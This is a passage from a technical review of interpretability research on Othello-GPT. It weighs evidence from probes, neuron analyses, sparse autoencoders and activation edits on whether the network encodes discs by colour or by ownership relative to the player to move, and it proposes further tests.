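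These findings partly presuppose the relative target. Lin's group used the relative probe to identify what a neuron writes, and the researcher with the smaller network trained probes on relative labels. Researchers could check directly, without relying on the labels, whether the same neuron fires and writes the same vector when Black plays A4 and when White does.

Lin's group also looked at how the network finds legal moves. They took every pattern of discs that makes a move legal, such as C7 empty, C6 theirs and C5 mine, and looked for neurons that fire when one of a few patterns for the same move is present. Across 60,000 boards, 610 neurons matched such a set of patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. In layers 4 to 6, these neurons covered about three quarters of all the patterns.

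The researchers wrote the patterns in terms of mine and theirs, but this didn't guarantee a good match. Suppose the network had used separate neurons for the two players. A neuron for Black's version of a pattern would never fire wrongly, but it would miss the pattern on White's turns, about half of the time. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, its F1 score would be

2 · 1 · 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

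So a score above 0.99 means that the same neuron works for both players.

Removing one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5 percentage points on average and hardly affected other squares. In layer 7, removal raised the probability by 15 points, so those neurons make their moves less likely. The network therefore uses these neurons, although each one in layers 3 to 6 has a small effect. Some of them may respond to an earlier signal that the move is legal rather than to the individual discs, so a high score doesn't prove that a neuron takes each disc's relative state as input.

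*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* took a similar approach, fitting a decision tree to each neuron from the true state of the board. It found the neurons that check for outflanked discs mainly in layers 5 and 6. Decision trees would allow a fairer comparison of the two targets, because a tree can compute an XOR. One set of trees could take the relative board as input, and another could take the colours plus the side to move. Both could describe a neuron such as 1393, but the colour tree would need separate branches for the two players.

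### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder leaves the researcher less room to choose a target. It is a separate small network that learns to rebuild activations from a limited number of building blocks. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, a 2024 study of chess and Othello networks, gives the form

x ≈ f₁(x) · d₁ + f₂(x) · d₂ + … + b

where each dᵢ is a fixed direction, b is a constant vector, and each fᵢ(x) is zero or positive and usually zero. Training sets the directions and the rule for computing each fᵢ from the activations alone, so nobody has to decide in advance whether a feature should mean "black" or "mine". The researcher brings in labels only afterwards, to find out what the features mean.

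He and colleagues applied this method to an Othello network of their own, with six layers and 1.2 million parameters. They trained a separate dictionary on the output of each attention and MLP layer and described features by the boards that activate them. In the middle layers, many features represented a particular square holding the player's own piece or the opponent's. They report that the method found every type of feature that earlier researchers had found with probes. This is good evidence that relative features can appear without relative labels in training. However, He and colleagues already knew the probing results when they interpreted the features, and they don't report how many features fit colour better than ownership.

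Robert Huben's search in 2024 was much less successful. Huben trained a copy of Othello-GPT on 640,000 games and an autoencoder with 1,024 features on its layer 6. Linear probes for empty, own and enemy gave 180 good classifiers of single squares. Only nine of the autoencoder's features were as good, and all nine detected only whether a square was empty. After changes to the method and the layer, the number of good features rose to 33.

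Huben's search used relative labels, so it did not test colour. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* describes the states in that search as black, white and empty, which would wrongly suggest that the method had failed on colour.

The low count could mean that the network does not represent the board mainly as individual discs in late layers, where it is already computing legal moves. It could also be a limitation of autoencoders. Training penalises them for using many features at once, so they may learn one feature for a common group of discs instead of a separate feature for each disc. Neither explanation favours colour over side-relative labels, since a board has the same number of discs under both.

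The next two studies also scored features against only one target. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders from ten random starting points and tallied which squares their features could classify. In layer 1, these were mostly corners and edges, and central squares were more prominent by layers 2 and 4. Du and colleagues call the target "tile color", but their labels mark each square as empty, the player's piece or the opponent's piece. Cao and colleagues compared eight kinds of autoencoder, each with 8,192 features, using measures from *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They also scored features only for mine, theirs and empty.

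Using only relative labels matters less for some measures than for others. The table gives the scores of four imaginary features for one square that always holds a disc, if black and white, and the two players' turns, are equally common and independent:

| The feature fires for | Precision for "mine" | F1 for "mine" | Precision for "black" | F1 for "black" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| my disc, on either player's turn | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
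| a black disc, on either player's turn | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| a black disc, on Black's turns only | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| any disc | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Cao and colleagues' coverage measure takes the best single feature for each state of each square and averages the F1 scores. They leave out the scores for empty squares but still divide by all 192 states, so coverage can't exceed 0.667. Their highest result is about 0.5, which corresponds to an average F1 of 0.75 for "mine" and "theirs". A feature that fires for any disc would have an F1 of around 0.67, so coverage is weak evidence that the autoencoders recovered ownership.

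Their other measure is more informative. It rebuilds the board using only features that predict some state with a precision of at least 0.95, and the best of the eight autoencoders reached an F1 of 0.938. In the table, only the first and third features would meet that threshold for "mine". But the third would meet it equally well for "black", so the score doesn't show that the features are relative. Scoring the same autoencoders for colour would test this, and it would require new labels but no new training. If their features are like the first, almost none would meet the threshold for "black" or "white", and the colour board would be nearly impossible to rebuild. If they are like the third, both boards could be rebuilt equally well.

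### Comparing activations without naming a variable

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard avoided board labels altogether. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. The unsupervised version finds this map without using information about which activations come from the same game position. After mapping, the similarity between models was often high, for example 91.3% between GPT-2 and Bart on computer-generated games.

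The result is only indirect evidence about colour and relative state. If one model stored colours and the other stored "mine" and "theirs", no linear map could translate fully between them, because the translation involves an XOR. High similarity therefore suggests that the models store the board in the same form, but doesn't show which form. The models may also have represented little of the board. For this comparison, Yuan and Søgaard used versions trained on only 20,000 games, and on computer-generated games the top predicted move was illegal between 24% and 38% of the time. Much of the similarity could come from simpler information, such as the latest move.

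They also found that the square whose vector was closest to that of the model's preferred move was often next to it on the board. This is evidence that the models learn the layout of the squares, but not that they track who owns the discs.

A different comparison without labels could distinguish the two forms. If the network stores relative state, every disc that isn't flipped changes sign after each move and changes back after the next one. The activations should then be more alike two moves apart than one move apart. If the network stores colour, they should simply drift further apart. Suppose the board has 24 discs, each move flips two of them, and no disc flips twice. Ignoring new discs and giving each disc a value of +1 or −1, the squared distances are:

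| What the network stores | One move apart | Two moves apart |
|---|---|---|
| Relative state | 88 | 16 |
| Colour | 8 | 16 |

The side to move also alternates, so the researcher should first subtract the average activations at each move number, which removes anything that all games share. The test would suit the early and middle layers best, because later layers contain the legal moves, which alternate between the two players regardless of how the network stores the board.

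To detect illegal moves, Cao and colleagues already measure the distance between activations one move apart, but they don't report the distance between activations two moves apart. Comparing the two distances would take little extra work.

### Edits on both players' turns

The most direct evidence of use comes from changing the activations and checking whether the predicted moves change with them. Li and colleagues changed the recorded colour of a disc by repeatedly adjusting the activations until their nonlinear colour probe gave the new answer. Nanda and colleagues replaced this procedure with a single addition in each layer:

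x′ = x + α · v

where v is the probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" on one square and α sets the size of the change. Both methods were tried on 1,000 partial games. The score counts the moves that the network wrongly includes or leaves out, compared with the legal moves on the edited board:

| Edit | Average errors, changing a disc's owner | Average errors, removing a disc |
|---|---|---|
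| none | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| adjusting activations through the colour probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| adding a relative direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

We can't tell from the similar scores of 0.12 and 0.10 which variable the network uses. In any one position the side to move is fixed, so changing a disc from mine to theirs also changes its colour. Removing a disc doesn't distinguish the two variables either, because both targets label empty squares the same way.

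The success of the edits through the colour probe doesn't show that the network stores colour. If that probe computes colour from the relative state and the side to move, its score is roughly (u · x)(w · x), where u reads the relative state and w reads the side. The direction in which this score rises fastest is

(w · x) · u + (u · x) · w

The first term points along u on Black's turns and against it on White's turns, which is required to make a disc blacker in a network that stores relative state. The second term acts on the network's record of whose turn it is, so a researcher could test this explanation by checking whether the edits also disturb that record.

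Cao and colleagues made a similar comparison without editing anything. From the same position, they compared a legal move that flips a particular disc with one that doesn't. Over 1,000 such pairs, the gap between the probe's "mine" and "theirs" scores for that disc changed by 13.98 on average from one move to the other. The network's activations clearly reflect the flip, but the same player is to move in both cases, so colour and relative state again change together.

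They also warn that when an unflipped disc changes from "mine" to "theirs" in their plots, this reflects the labelling convention and isn't a finding about the network. This is only partly right, because the convention explains why the correct label changes, but a probe with fixed weights can output the new label only if the activations change too.

To separate the two variables, the same edit has to work on both players' turns. Consider adding one fixed vector that turns "theirs" into "mine" when Black is to move:

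| What the network stores | Effect on Black's turns | Effect on White's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Relative state | theirs becomes mine | theirs becomes mine |
| Colour | white becomes black, so theirs becomes mine | a black disc stays black, so theirs stays theirs |

Nanda and colleagues edited the network with one "mine" vector and one "theirs" vector per square for all moves, which left an average of 0.10 errors. If the network stored colour, these vectors would fail on White's turns and leave about 2.72 errors there, the same as with no edit. The average would then be at least 1.36 if half of the test positions had White to move. Even if every other edit left no errors, an average of 0.10 means that such failures made up at most 0.10 / 2.72, or about 4%, of the cases. So unless nearly all the test positions had the same player to move, the vectors worked on both players' turns. This is the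 strongest published evidence that later layers use the relative state. Reporting the errors separately for odd and even moves would confirm it.

In his first edits, Nanda reversed the activations' component along a square's direction after layer 4, and the network's predicted legal moves mostly changed as expected. This result doesn't show whether the network stores a disc's colour or whether the disc belongs to the player to move, because reversing a stored colour would also give the disc to the other player, whoever was to move.

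Copying a component from one player's turn to the other's would be another good test. In the example game, after C5 and C6, it is Black's turn and the black disc on D4 is "mine". After Black plays C7, it is White's turn and the same disc is "theirs". Suppose a researcher copies the component for D4 from the first position into the second:

| What the component carries | D4 after the copy | White's legal moves |
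|---|---|---|
| "mine" | belongs to White | B5, B6, B7, E6, F5, F6 |
| "black" | still belongs to Black | B5, B7, C4, D3, E6, F5 |

C4 and D3 should become illegal and B6 and F6 legal if the component carries relative state, whereas nothing should change if it carries colour. A real test should use midgame positions, because the network may have memorised short openings. The researcher should also find the component using only pairs of positions with the same player to move. The two descriptions make the same predictions for these pairs, so the search would not favour either one. No published study appears to have run this test on Othello-GPT.

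The network may not rely only on the relative board to make its predictions. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onwards, the network often identifies all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probe first gets the whole board right. It may use simpler rules when few squares are empty. But editing the board in the second half of the game still worked, averaging 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit, so the later layers continue to use the relative state in that half.
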